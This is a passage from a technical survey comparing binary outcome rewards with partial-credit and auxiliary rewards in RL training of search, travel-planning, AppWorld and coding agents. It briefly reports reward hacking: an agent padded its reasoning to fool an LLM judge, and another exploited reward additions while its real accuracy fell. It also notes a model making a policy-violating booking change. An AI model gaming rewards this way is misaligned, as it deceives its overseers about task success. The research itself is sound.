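InfoAgent's recall bonus changes the objective, because an agent that fails after finding three of four entities still earns 0.75λ. Suppose one search strategy answers 50% of questions correctly and finds 20% of the entities when it fails, while a broader strategy answers 45% correctly and finds 90% when it fails. At λ = 0.5, the first earns 0.55 on average and the second about 0.70, so training favours the less accurate strategy. With these numbers, the same happens for any λ above about 0.13. The conflict disappears if the policy can learn to answer every question correctly, because a correct answer always earns more than a failure. The conflict matters while the policy still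 fails often, which is also when the bonus is most likely to lead it to its first successes.

Shaping becomes useful again when each step is credited separately, using the rewards from that step onwards. The shaping rewards from step t to the end add up to −Φ(s_t), so the method subtracts the progress the agent had made before step t. If a rollout finds three of four entities and then gives a wrong answer, its first search scores 0 and its final answer scores −0.75λ, which penalizes the step where the agent failed despite its earlier progress. The potential acts much like PPO's reward-predicting network, and a potential that predicts success badly will make the step scores noisier.

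### Choosing tasks instead of adding rewards

If the outcome reward works best on tasks that the policy sometimes solves, a developer can look for more of those tasks instead of changing the reward. *DAPO* does this during training through dynamic sampling, which replaces groups of attempts that all have the same outcome with mixed groups. Adding dynamic sampling as the last of several changes raised the score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 42% to 50%.

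Dynamic sampling fills the batch, but it doesn't make hard tasks more informative. At a 5% success rate, the algorithm has to draw about three groups of 8 rollouts for each one it keeps. A task the policy never solves uses up rollouts and contributes nothing, though a partial-credit reward could at least rank the failures.

Developers can also select tasks before training starts. In *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities*, Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared three sets of problems for training a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with GRPO, using 16 attempts per problem. The model scored best on the AIME after training on problems that the starting model solved sometimes but not always. Training on the hardest set gave worse results, which the researchers attribute to problems the model kept failing.

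The model's average reward at the start was 0.58 on the best set, 0.50 on the middle one and 0.17 on the hardest. If the model had a 17% success rate on every problem in the hardest set, 95% of groups of 16 attempts would still be mixed. So if a lack of mixed groups was the problem, the hardest set must have combined some solvable problems with many that the model almost never solved. These are mathematics problems without tools, so they are only indirect evidence about agents. Ji and colleagues also found that when training on the middle set stopped producing gains, switching to the hardest set brought further improvement, although they raised the length limit at the same time.

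Microsoft's ThinkingBox project applied the same idea to agents for office work. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 507 tasks in areas such as retail, travel and car insurance. The agent talks to a simulated user and changes records in a database, and a program then checks whether the right records, and only those, changed. The paper found that many failed attempts ended cleanly after valid actions, so an auxiliary reward for valid tool calls would have rewarded many failures.

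The training reward was just as strict. Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation* describes the final reward in this environment as pass or fail. According to PyTorchKR's *ThinkingBox-Training 공개* (2026), a report from a Korean developer community, the Microsoft team ran the starting model, Qwen3.8-27B, several times on each candidate task. They kept 187 tasks that the model sometimes passed and sometimes failed, then trained on this fixed set for 50 steps of GRPO.

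They tested the model before and after by running it 20 times on each benchmark task.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 51.70% | 60.78% |
| Tasks solved in all 20 attempts | 38 | 107 |
| Tasks solved at least once | 453 | 446 |

*ThinkingBox* (2026), Microsoft's own account by Tuhin Kundu and Mirco Milletari, also reports the rise from 38 to 107. In one example, a traveller asks to change a $1,450 hotel booking, which company policy does not allow without a manager's approval. The starting model made the change anyway in 15 of 20 attempts. After training, it left the booking unchanged in all 20.

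A binary reward on well-chosen tasks can therefore produce a large improvement without auxiliary rewards. However, the experiment did not include a second model trained with partial credit on the same 187 tasks, and such a model might have improved more. It is also unclear how far the improvement generalizes. PyTorchKR points out that Microsoft's post describes the benchmark and training tasks as covering different domains, while the project's code repository describes the domains as the same.

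The last row of the table is consistent with this kind of selection. The policy became much more reliable on tasks it could already solve sometimes, but it did not solve a wider range of tasks. The starting model failed all 20 attempts on 54 benchmark tasks, and the trained model did so on 61. The difference of seven is small and could be chance. Selecting for mixed outcomes removes tasks that the model always fails from the training set, so the policy gets no direct practice on them.

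Selecting tasks by difficulty can be combined with auxiliary rewards. AfterQuery trains on tasks that its fine-tuned model solves between 10% and 80% of the time, and also gives credit for each test passed. With groups of 8 attempts, the share of groups containing both successes and failures would be 57% at a 10% success rate and 83% at an 80% success rate, so even a well-filtered set can leave a fair number of groups without a correctness signal.

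A mixed group is only useful if the scores are right. Suppose the policy always solves a task but the grader wrongly fails 2% of attempts. About 15% of groups of 8 will then look mixed, and in a group with one false failure, that rollout gets an advantage of −2.65 even though it solved the task. Dynamic sampling makes this worse because it discards the accurate all-success groups and keeps the ones with false failures. Hugging Face guards against one source of these errors by reporting infrastructure faults separately instead of counting them as failures. Pu and colleagues also exclude rollouts that end because of a server fault.

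A fixed selection of tasks also becomes less suitable as the policy improves. In the AppWorld training run, all-failure groups disappeared within about 10 steps, even though Pu and colleagues had kept the hardest tasks. Later, as the average training reward passed 0.99, all-success groups came to predominate and the policy had less and less to learn from. The hardest tasks kept producing mixed groups long after the easier ones had stopped, and removing the hardest tasks lowered the final score. A filter based on the starting policy's success rate can therefore discard the tasks that would be most useful near the end of training.

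## Extra rewards in other search-agent experiments

*Repurposing Synthetic Data for Fine-Grained Search Agent Supervision* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced E-GRPO a month after InfoAgent appeared. E-GRPO rewards failed rollouts for the entities they found, much as InfoAgent's recall bonus did, but unlike that bonus, it improved accuracy. Of the experiments with a different result from InfoAgent's, this one is the most similar to it, so the easy-data explanation depends partly on how the two differ.

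### A recall bonus that improved accuracy

In E-GRPO, a correct rollout earns 1 and a wrong one earns α times its match rate. The match rate is the share of the question's entities that the agent named in its reasoning, divided by the highest share in the group. The rollout with the highest share therefore has a match rate of 1 even if it named only half the entities. A rollout that breaks the required format or runs over the length limit earns nothing.

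One question is to identify a European naval officer who led a polar expedition on a ship named after an Austrian admiral, proposed an international research project and won a British medal. The answer is Karl Weyprecht, and the listed entities are Tegetthoff (the admiral), the International Polar Year and the Royal Geographical Society's Founder's Medal. A model trained with ordinary GRPO named the admiral and the medal in its reasoning but answered Julius von Payer, who led the expedition with Weyprecht. With α = 0.3, E-GRPO would have given this rollout a reward of 0.2 if another rollout in the group had named all three entities. But the model had mentioned the medal only as something to look for, so naming an entity doesn't prove that the model found it.

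To check that matches track correctness, Zhao and colleagues had an existing 7-billion-parameter agent attempt each question in a sample eight times. Correct rollouts had a higher average match rate than wrong ones on 1,939 questions and a lower one on 487. This is weaker support than the four-to-one ratio suggests, because a correct rollout usually has to pass through the entities. The bonus ranks failures against each other, and the comparison does not test whether a failure with more matches was closer to success. Every question in the count had at least one success and one failure, so GRPO could have learned from all of them without a bonus.

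The training results are more direct evidence. The first two rows below give the average over seven question-answering benchmarks for a model trained with a local copy of Wikipedia. The last two give the average over four harder research benchmarks (GAIA, BrowseComp, BrowseComp-ZH and Xbench-DS) for models trained on the live web.

| Model and test | After SFT | GRPO | E-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local 7B, tested on local Wikipedia | 60.2 | 61.4 | 64.2 |
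| Local 7B, tested on the live web | 64.7 | 66.2 | 67.8 |
| Web 7B, research benchmarks | 22.0 | 24.4 | 26.6 |
| Web 30B, research benchmarks | 30.8 | 32.7 | 33.6 |

The web 7B model improved most on GAIA, from 33.0% to 36.9%, and on BrowseComp, from 6.3% to 9.3%. The 30B model gained between 0.6 and 1.4 points. The paper gives no error bars, and GAIA has only 103 questions here, so the 30B model's 0.9-point gain there is about one question.

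The bonus also helped the models solve a wider range of questions. The web 7B model solved an average of 36.0% of questions at least once in three attempts with GRPO and 39.7% with E-GRPO. For the 30B model, the share rose from 46.2% to 48.3%. But in Microsoft's experiment with a pass-or-fail reward, the model became more reliable without solving a wider range of tasks.

### How the experiment differed from InfoAgent's

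| | InfoAgent | E-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as finding an entity | A retrieved snippet or page is relevant to it | The agent's reasoning contains its exact name |
| Recall | Share of all the entities | That share divided by the best in the group |
| Weight of the bonus | 0.5 and 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Training questions | 5,700 | 1,000 for each setting |
| Difficulty filter | Solved in 25% to 75% of four attempts | None described |
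| Length limit in training | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
| Group size | 8 | 8 |

InfoAgent and E-GRPO used the same group size, so group size can't explain their different results. Both also apply one advantage to the whole rollout. This weakens the credit-assignment explanation for InfoAgent's result, since E-GRPO improved accuracy without assigning credit to individual searches.

Scaling by the best rollout has the same effect as increasing the bonus's weight. In a group where every rollout fails, it multiplies every reward by the same number, which cancels out. In a mixed group, it can raise the reward for a failed rollout. If the best rollout names two of four entities, a failed one that names the same two earns 0.3 instead of 0.15.

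Where the method looks for entities could matter more. Zhao and colleagues also counted names anywhere in the rollout, including in tool results, and found many more wrong rollouts with high match rates. Often a search result contained the entity but the agent never used it. InfoAgent's bonus judged retrieved text, so it may have rewarded many such failures. Zhao and colleagues did not train a model with the broader count, so it isn't clear how much this choice affects accuracy.

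They also tried having a language model judge the reasoning. The agent learned to earn credit by padding its reasoning with plausible phrases that didn't name the right entities. Exact matching prevented this but missed spelling variants and abbreviations. When they added five to ten variants of each name, the 30B model's scores rose by at most 0.7 points.

The weight of the bonus is another plausible explanation. In E-GRPO, accuracy on all four research benchmarks rose as the weight, α, increased from 0 to 0.3, then fell on most at 0.5. The smallest non-zero weight InfoAgent tested was 0.5, so it never tried 0.3, the value that worked best in E-GRPO.

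A rough calculation shows why this could matter. Suppose failures in a group of 8 rollouts earn an average of 44% of the maximum bonus, as estimated earlier for InfoAgent. At a weight of 0.3, a failure with the maximum bonus gets a positive advantage only if at most one rollout succeeds. The limit rises to two successes at a weight of 0.5 and six at 0.9. On questions of medium difficulty, InfoAgent's larger weight would therefore have reinforced many wrong answers, while E-GRPO's would rarely have done so.

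A bonus that faded during training worked about as well as a constant one. When α fell from 0.3 to 0 over the first 60 of 80 steps, the 30B model's scores stayed within 0.6 points of those with a constant α and above those of ordinary GRPO on all four benchmarks. The bonus may matter mostly early in training, or mostly in all-failure groups, where α cancels out until it reaches zero. The gains are too small to distinguish between these explanations.

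### Whether E-GRPO's training questions were easy

Zhao and colleagues trained the local 7B model on 1,000 questions they generated with the method of ASearcher, an earlier search-agent project. They trained both web models on another 1,000 they generated with the SailorFog-QA method, which samples connected entities from a knowledge graph and obscures their details.

Zhang and colleagues had already counted o3's tool calls on a sample of 800 of ASearcher's published questions. The median was one and the mean was 5.4, compared with a mean of 20.3 on InfoAgent's questions. If the newly generated questions resemble the published ones, E-GRPO gained 2.8 points on questions that are structurally much easier than InfoAgent's. This counts against the easy-data explanation if "easy" means needing few tool calls.

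This evidence is weaker if "easy" means that the starting model often succeeds. o3 can answer from memory many questions that a 7B model has to look up, and the E-GRPO paper does not report how often the starting models solved their training questions. Those models may have often failed on questions that were trivial for o3.

The results are consistent with that. The outcome reward improved these models little, adding only 1.2 points to the local 7B model's average after SFT, whereas it more than tripled InfoAgent's BrowseComp score. That left more room for a bonus to help. The small gain could be due to a shortage of mixed groups, but it could also be due to the small training set or short runs. When the researchers extended the 30B runs from 80 to 120 steps, both methods levelled off and E-GRPO kept its lead.

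Second, the bonus helped the web 7B model more than the 30B model, by 2.2 points compared with 0.9, although both trained on the SailorFog-QA questions. The larger model presumably solved more of them, so the easy-data explanation predicts this difference. But the two models also differ in architecture and generation, and each comparison uses only one pair of training runs.

### Rewards for retrieving the answer

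Four months before InfoAgent, Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025) tested a retrieval bonus and proposed a similar reason for its failure. Their paper, *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, built on Search-R1, an early method for training search agents with an outcome reward alone. They gave a failed rollout an extra 0.1 if it followed the required format and its retrieved passages contained the correct answer.

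With GRPO, adding the bonus raised average accuracy over seven benchmarks from 38.2% to 38.5% for a 3B model but lowered it from 42.0% to 41.0% for a 7B model. With PPO, it lowered accuracy from 38.9% to 34.0% for the 3B model and from 43.4% to 41.9% for the 7B model. Larger bonuses made the 7B model worse. Jin and colleagues suggest that the outcome reward already provides enough signal to learn good queries, because a search that finds relevant information leads directly to a correct answer.

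They trained on Natural Questions, which usually takes one search per question, and HotpotQA, which requires combining documents. They describe difficulty by question type, not by success rate. After training with GRPO and no retrieval bonus, the 7B model correctly answered 45.8% of Natural Questions test items and 41.2% of HotpotQA's. If the training questions were similar, the policy was solving them at a medium rate by the end, so the bonus failed under roughly the conditions that Zhang and colleagues wanted their filter to produce.

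Another possible explanation is the design of the bonus. If the agent answered wrongly even though the retrieved text contained the correct answer, it failed at reading rather than searching. The bonus then reduces the penalty for this error but gives the policy no information about how to fix it.

Huang and colleagues got a better result from the same signal. They added 0.25 to the reward of any rollout, successful or not, that retrieved a document containing the answer. F1 rose from 53.7 to 57.1 on HotpotQA and from 57.3 to 59.3 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, but did not change on TriviaQA, where one search is often enough. Their 14,000 training questions included 8,200 that needed three or four hops, so their data were structurally harder than those of Jin and colleagues. That fits the easy-data explanation, but the two teams also used different models, gave bonuses of different sizes, and rewarded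 different rollouts.

### Format rewards

Jin and colleagues also tested a format reward, with clearer results. The model's query reaches the search engine only if the model puts it between special tags. With the format reward, a wrong answer in the right format earned 0.2 or 0.4, depending on the model's size, and a correct answer in the wrong format lost the same amount. The table gives the change in average accuracy, in percentage points. A base model has learned only to predict text, while an instruct model has also been trained to follow instructions.

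| Model size | Base, PPO | Base, GRPO | Instruct, PPO | Instruct, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | +8.6 | +7.0 | +0.9 | −1.7 |
| 7B | +0.3 | +7.0 | −1.5 | −1.8 |
| 14B | −2.0 | +2.9 | +2.3 | +2.5 |

Accuracy fell in four of the twelve comparisons, although the paper describes the improvement as consistent. The average gain was 4.0 points for base models and 0.1 for instruct models. In the 3B base model trained with PPO, the gain came mostly from questions that need several searches. Accuracy rose from 8.8% to 32.3% on Bamboogle, a small multi-hop benchmark, but only from 40.6% to 42.8% on Natural Questions. With the outcome reward, this model had learned to answer simple questions but not to search repeatedly.

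The base and instruct models trained on the same questions, so the questions' structural difficulty can't explain why the reward helped the base models more. A better explanation is that base models often failed because they lacked a skill that the format reward taught directly. So whether an auxiliary reward is redundant seems to depend on what the model can already do.

*Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* describes a similar test on a 7B instruct model, in which a small reward for wrong answers in the right format had almost no effect across three runs. The training questions came from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, and the paper calls the first two relatively simple. The reward may have had so little effect because the training set was easy, or because the starting model already followed the format.

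A model that never searches needs a stronger incentive to search. *R1-Searcher* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) began training with a stage of 350 questions in which the reward did not depend on the answer. A rollout earned 0.5 for searching at least once and 0.5 for correct format. When the team skipped this stage for a Llama model, it stopped searching and answered from memory. The team rated the 350 questions as medium difficulty on its own scale.

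Format rewards don't always help a model start learning, however. Jin and colleagues also trained a 7B reasoning model, apparently with the format reward included. It rarely called the search engine early in training, so it had few successful searches to learn from. Its training collapsed with GRPO, and its final average was 10.0%.

### Harder questions with the same reward

Song and colleagues also varied difficulty while keeping the reward fixed. They counted how many attempts Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct needed to answer each question correctly, and called questions that took 10 to 20 attempts "medium" and those that took more than 20 "difficult". This corresponds to a success rate of roughly 5% to 10% on medium questions and below about 5% on difficult ones, so even the medium questions were hard for that model.

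One copy of the related base model was trained on 3,648 medium and 4,500 difficult questions. For a second copy, medium questions replaced the difficult ones. Average accuracy on three benchmarks was 60.8% with the difficult questions and 58.8% without them. Most of the gain came from HotpotQA, where accuracy was 65.4% with them and 61.8% without. The copy trained with difficult questions also searched more and wrote longer responses.

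Both copies received the same rewards, so the experiment does not test whether an auxiliary reward helps more on harder questions. It does show that a model can still learn from a reward based on the final answer when many of the questions are hard. Training on harder questions produced learning that the easier set did not, without any reward for intermediate progress.

The answer reward in that experiment was F1, which allows partial credit. Song and colleagues compared it with two yes-or-no rewards. Average accuracy was 39.7% when the answer had to match the reference exactly, 59.5% when it only had to contain the reference, and 60.6% with F1. A more lenient yes-or-no check therefore achieved nearly all of F1's improvement over exact matching. Exact matching rejects correct answers that are worded differently, so the measured success rate is lower than the true one. A partial-credit reward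 can then appear to solve a problem of sparse success when the actual problem is that the grading is too strict.

*Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* also reports gains from training on hard questions without an auxiliary reward. Its team sampled 256 rollouts per question, which gives a much better estimate of the success rate than InfoAgent's four. They kept questions with success rates of 2.5% to 10% from a harder dataset and 2.5% to 50% from the original one. At a success rate of 5%, only about a third of groups of 8 rollouts contain both successes and failures, but training on the selected questions still improved the agent. They also removed faulty questions, so selection may not explain all of the improvement. They did not retest the format reward on the harder set.

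### A plateau with several possible causes

In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) trained a 4B search agent with a reward for correctness alone. The agent improved until about step 2,000, then stalled below the published results of a 3B Search-R1 agent. Verma attributes the plateau partly to groups in which every rollout had the same result, but the chapters on this agent include no success rates for the training questions.

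Verma next replaced the exact-match reward with F1, removed the division by the standard deviation and added dynamic sampling. Training became more stable and plateaued somewhat higher, but the agent still often answered from memory. Allowing up to four turns then raised accuracy on multi-hop questions by about 15 points. The earlier limit had cut the agent off before it could finish, a problem that no reward could have fixed.

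The next version added a reward for basing the answer on retrieved text, and penalties for tool calls, repeated searches and malformed calls. The reward and penalties applied whether or not the answer was correct. Between steps 500 and 1,000, the training score rose to about 0.50 while accuracy on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Training collapsed around step 1,302.

Verma then made the extra rewards depend on correctness. If B is the sum of the four additions, the new reward was

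R = F1 + F1 · σ(F1) · B,

where σ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0.5 at an F1 of 0 to about 0.73 at an F1 of 1. When the answer has no overlap with the reference, F1 is 0 and the additions count for nothing. This prevents the agent from earning a reward for a completely wrong answer, but it also means the additions can't help when every rollout in a group fails completely. E-GRPO's bonus does the reverse, applying only to failures.

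According to Verma, this change stopped the agent from exploiting the additions. A comparison run with F1 alone collapsed by about step 600, which suggests the extra rewards made training more stable. But the original correctness-only run lasted more than 2,000 steps, so other settings probably contributed to the collapse.

The final agent still averaged 28.2% across six benchmarks, below the 3B Search-R1 agent's 33.9%, although it scored higher on TriviaQA and HotpotQA. Even the gains on individual benchmarks are uncertain. Two evaluations of another checkpoint, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma has not resolved the discrepancy. The final agent's scores on TriviaQA (61.1%) and Natural Questions (33.3%) are also identical to those reported for an earlier run that changed only the search tool's description, so the gated reward may not have produced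 them.

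## Experiments that vary reward density and task difficulty in one environment

The search-agent results are hard to compare because each team used its own questions, model and reward. Other teams have varied either the reward or the task difficulty in one environment while keeping most other settings fixed. These experiments come closer to testing the easy-data explanation, though none varied both at once.

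### Four rewards for the same travel plans

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained agents on TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which the agent looks up flights, hotels and restaurants in a local database and writes an itinerary. One easy request is for a three-day trip for one person from Washington to Myrtle Beach on a budget of $1,400. A hard one is for a week in three Texas cities for two people, without flights, in rooms that allow smoking and preferably aren't shared.

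A checker compares the plan with eight commonsense rules, such as not repeating a restaurant, and with the user's constraints, such as the budget. The plan succeeds only if it satisfies all of them. Kimi-K2.5, a model with about a trillion parameters, succeeded on 11.8% of requests.

Because the checker scores each rule separately, the researchers could reward the same plan in four ways:

- The binary reward gives 1 for success and 0 otherwise.
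- The category reward gives a point for meeting all the commonsense rules, a point for meeting all the user's constraints, and a point for success.
- The dense reward adds to this the share of rules met in each category.
- The staged reward is the dense reward for two passes over the training tasks, the category reward for two more, and the binary reward for the last.

The STAR project started with SFT on 1,198 successful rollouts from a stronger model. It then used GRPO with groups of 8 rollouts on 1,000 new requests, of which 40% were easy, 30% medium and 30% hard. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 test requests that each model solved.

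| Model | After SFT | Binary | Category | Dense | Staged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 6.9 | 33.8 | 30.1 | 33.1 | 34.9 |
| 3B | 12.2 | 46.6 | 48.2 | 47.0 | 49.9 |
| 7B | 19.7 | 60.9 | 58.9 | 62.8 | 57.0 |

The results give little support to Wu and colleagues' conclusion that outcome feedback alone is insufficient for long tasks. The binary reward never came first, trailing the best alternative by 1.1, 3.3 and 1.9 points. But with 1,000 test requests, each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and the difference between two scores has one of about 2.2. The gaps also overstate the alternatives' advantage, because each compares the binary reward with whichever of three others happened to score highest.

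The binary reward also scored 3.7 points higher than the category reward at 1.5B and 3.9 points higher than the staged reward at 7B. Both leads are larger than any of its deficits against the other rewards. The average scores across the three model sizes are 47.1% for binary, 45.7% for category, 47.6% for dense and 47.3% for staged. Training with the binary reward raised the SFT models' scores by 27 to 41 points.

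Sampling error covers only the choice of test requests, but training runs also differ by chance. There is a hint of how much in another experiment, in which the team discarded groups where every rollout had the same reward, without sampling replacements. Such groups contribute nothing under GRPO anyway, so discarding them should change little except the weight of the remaining groups. Yet success rose from 30.1% to 36.9% for the 1.5B model and fell from 62.8% to 58.4% for the 7B model. Some of that is probably chance, and if so, a gap of two or three points between rewards is very weak evidence that one is better.

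### What the dense reward taught

The SFT models rarely succeeded, so partial credit could have helped. If every training task had the average success rate from the test set, 44% of the first groups of 8 attempts would have contained both successes and failures for the 1.5B model, 65% for the 3B model and 83% for the 7B model. The true shares were probably lower, because tasks vary in difficulty.

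The easy-data explanation predicts the largest benefit for the 1.5B model, which had the fewest successes to learn from. Compared with the binary reward, however, the dense reward lowered success by 0.7 points at 1.5B and raised it by 0.4 at 3B and 1.9 at 7B. The staged reward raised success most at 3B and lowered it by 3.9 points at 7B. These differences don't support the explanation, but they are too small to refute it.

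In the training curves, the two smaller models learned faster with the staged reward, while the 1.5B model made little clear progress early on with the binary reward. An auxiliary reward may therefore have saved training time without much changing the final result.

Final success probably changed so little because the dense reward mostly improved plans that still failed one of the user's constraints. At 3B, plans met all the commonsense rules 82.5% of the time after training with the dense reward and 76.1% with the binary reward, but they met all the user's constraints 47.6% and 47.7% of the time, respectively. Overall success was only about a point below the constraint figures, so the constraints were the main limit on success. A policy can therefore earn more partial credit by improving on parts of the task that don't limit its success.

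Wu and colleagues also tested whether training on travel plans affected other skills, using seven question-answering benchmarks and a Wikipedia search tool. The 7B model's average accuracy fell from 41.9% after SFT to 36.7% after training with the dense reward, which the researchers attribute to overfitting to travel planning. But the binary reward also lowered it, to 38.7%, while the category reward raised it slightly, to 42.9%, so density alone can't explain the order. Nearly half of the dense reward's drop comes from Bamboogle, a small benchmark, and for the 3B model neither the dense nor the binary reward lowered the average.

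### Difficulty varied under only one reward

The team then trained the 3B model with the staged reward on sets of 1,000 requests that were all easy, all medium or all hard. The table combines these runs with the earlier comparison of rewards at the same model size. A dash marks a combination that the team did not run.

| Training requests | Binary | Category | Dense | Staged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
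| Easy | – | – | – | 45.3 |
| Medium | – | – | – | 41.1 |
| Hard | – | – | – | 25.9 |
| Mixed | 46.6 | 48.2 | 47.0 | 49.9 |

Difficulty affected scores more than the choice of reward did. Scores span 24 points across the difficulty levels in the last column, but only 3.3 points across the rewards in the bottom row.

But the easy-data explanation predicts that the binary reward would do about as well as the staged one on easy requests and much worse on hard ones. Wu and colleagues did not train with the binary reward on the easy set or the hard set, two runs that would have given a first measurement. They acknowledge that they varied one factor at a time and did not explore interactions.

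"Easy" and "hard" refer to the number of constraints, not to the policy's success rate, though the two are related. To collect SFT examples, the researchers ran the stronger model on 5,000 requests and kept the successes, which were 627 easy, 373 medium and 198 hard rollouts. If the requests were split evenly across the three levels, the stronger model produced a usable success on about 38% of easy requests, 22% of medium ones and 12% of hard ones. The 3B model's rates would have been lower.

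The collapse on hard requests does not fit well with the idea that partial credit solves the problem of rare success. Wu and colleagues blame sparse rewards, since complete successes are so rare on these requests. But in the first two passes the policy earned credit for every rule it met, in the next two it earned credit for each category, and only in the last pass was the reward binary.

The hard-trained model also met all the user's constraints about as often as the easy-trained one (47.2% of plans compared with 46.9%), but it did worse on the commonsense rules (48.4% compared with 79.7%). Its training run was severely unstable, so sparse rewards may not have been the cause. Partial credit didn't fix the problem, whereas adding easier requests brought the score to 49.9%.

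### More attempts instead of partial credit

Pu and colleagues argue that researchers use denser rewards because they sample too few rollouts per task. The team tested whether sampling more rollouts per task makes partial credit unnecessary.

Their recipe, CANOPY, uses groups of 32, a binary reward that requires every unit test to pass, a mild penalty for drifting from the starting model, and only one update per batch of rollouts. They trained Qwen3-14B with it on AppWorld's 90 training tasks, without SFT. In February 2026 the trained policy topped the public leaderboard with 86.9% on Test-Normal, the benchmark's standard set of 168 test tasks.

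That score comes from a single test run in which the agent could take 100 turns. With the 50-turn limit used in training, the policy averaged 79.5% over four test runs, compared with 22.8% for the untrained model. Pu and colleagues used 79.5% as the baseline for measuring the effect of each part of the recipe, retraining once for each change.

| Change to the recipe | Test-Normal | Difference |
|---|---|---|
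| None | 79.5 | |
| Partial credit for the share of tests passed | 77.7 | −1.8 |
| Loss averaged within each rollout first | 74.1 | −5.4 |
| Hardest tasks removed | 73.5 | −6.0 |
| No penalty for drifting | 72.5 | −7.0 |
| Groups of 8 | 63.1 | −16.4 |
| Two updates per batch | 62.1 | −17.4 |

Partial credit had the smallest effect, lowering the score by 1.8 points. The researchers estimate that randomness in the test attempts gives each score a standard error of about half a point. This estimate excludes variation between training runs, so they treat the loss as only suggestive. Still, a large benefit from partial credit looks unlikely under these conditions.

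The conditions favoured the binary reward, though. The policy practised on the same 90 tasks at every step. Groups in which every rollout failed soon disappeared, and by the end nearly every rollout succeeded, so the training tasks were easy for the policy for most of the run. The result therefore fits two explanations equally well. Partial credit may be redundant because the tasks are easy, or because the policy gets enough attempts.

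To separate these ideas, the team would have needed to test partial credit with small groups, which they did not do:

| Group size | Binary reward | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 79.5 | 77.7 |
| 8 | 63.1 | not tested |

If partial credit compensates for too few attempts, it should recover much of the 16.4-point loss in the untested condition. If it recovers little, small groups must lower performance for some other reason.

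Part of the 16.4-point difference may come from the amount of training data. The run with groups of 8 used the same number of steps, so it trained on only a quarter of the rollouts, 64,800 instead of 259,200. Pu and colleagues therefore treat the 16.4 points as an upper limit on the effect of missing signal, and they call a comparison with equal numbers of rollouts the most important open check on their central claim.

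The small-group policy was also succeeding on 93% of its training rollouts by the last step, so at most about 6 of the 90 training tasks could have remained unsolved. It had learned nearly all the training tasks and still did much worse on new ones. More attempts may have helped mainly by exposing the policy to a wider variety of successful rollouts, which partial credit would not provide.

STAR offers indirect evidence about the empty cell because it compared dense and binary rewards with groups of 8, and its starting policies succeeded so rarely that many groups had no success. Pu and colleagues' argument implies that partial credit should have helped there, and they cite STAR as a study whose small models needed denser rewards. However, the best alternative to the binary reward gained between 1 and 3 points. STAR also studied a different task, travel planning, and had SFT and a supply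 of easy requests, so this evidence is far from decisive.

### Opposite findings about the hardest tasks

An earlier AppWorld project, *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents* (2025), did use partial credit with small groups. Its method, LOOP, samples six rollouts per task and compares each one's reward, the share of unit tests passed, with the average of the others. Adding AppWorld's hardest tier of tasks to the training set hurt performance, so the team trained without it. Their 32-billion-parameter model reached 72.6% on Test-Normal.

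Removing the hardest tasks lowered CANOPY's score by 6.0 points. Pu and colleagues attribute the contradiction to group size. At a success rate of 5%, a group of 6 contains at least one success about a quarter of the time, while a group of 32 does about four-fifths of the time.

That may be right, but it is hard to reconcile with their account of partial credit. LOOP gave partial credit, so the policy could learn even from a group of six failed rollouts, provided some passed more tests than others. If partial credit made up for too few rollouts, the hardest tasks should have been usable. Either partial credit compensated poorly or the tasks hurt training for a different reason. LOOP was tested only with partial credit, so its result doesn't show whether a binary reward would have done better or worse with six rollouts.

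CANOPY also did not test removing the hardest tasks when groups were small. In its comparison, the run without those tasks had a smaller training set, which could account for some of the 6.0 points.

Comparisons between AppWorld projects are risky. Pu and colleagues' runs stalled at around 47% until they fixed faults in the server that runs the simulated apps, after which comparable recipes reached 73% to 74%. A fault that makes a correct rollout look like a failure can evidently affect scores more than the choice between binary and partial credit.

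### A small penalty in the software-repair test

Pu and colleagues also applied their approach to software repair. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on 5,639 tasks from 1,667 code repositories, using groups of 16 rollouts because each one required a lot of compute. They tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues, and excluded the benchmark's repositories from the training set. Average success rose from 31.3% to 47.9%, and to 50.2% with a larger test-time budget.

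They present this as a success for outcome-only training, but the reward had three levels. A patch earned 1 if it passed the tests and 0 if it failed them. A rollout earned −0.2 if it crashed, timed out, or produced no patch or one that could not be applied. That penalty is an auxiliary reward by the definition used here, because it distinguishes between failures.

The penalty for producing no patch may not have been minor. Suppose 12 rollouts in a group of 16 produce wrong patches and 4 produce none. If the run normalized rewards as on AppWorld, each wrong patch gets an advantage of +0.58 and each missing patch gets −1.73. A penalty of −0.01 or −1 would give the same advantages, because normalization cancels the penalty's size when every rollout fails. Groups in which every rollout fails were probably common early in training, because the starting model failed all four of its attempts on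 56% of the benchmark's tasks.

Learning to submit something testable could help an agent reach its first successes, much as format rewards helped the base models in the search experiments. The team didn't train a version without the penalty, so the penalty's contribution is unknown. The software-repair result shows that an agent can improve a great deal without credit for partly correct patches, but not that rewarding correctness alone was enough.

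### Difficulty and reward density in text games

Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, used TextWorld, which generates text adventure games. In one game, the player takes a keycard from a case, unlocks a chest with it, opens the chest and takes out a calendar. The researchers could vary structural difficulty directly by setting the number of rooms and objects and the length of the solution.

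They trained a 1.5B model with PPO on four versions of a game with a four-step solution, apparently rewarding only completion.

| Game | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 2 rooms, 3 objects | 17% | 88% |
| 8 rooms, 3 objects | 7% | 68% |
| 2 rooms, 12 objects | 8% | 54% |
| 8 rooms, 12 objects | 3% | 51% |

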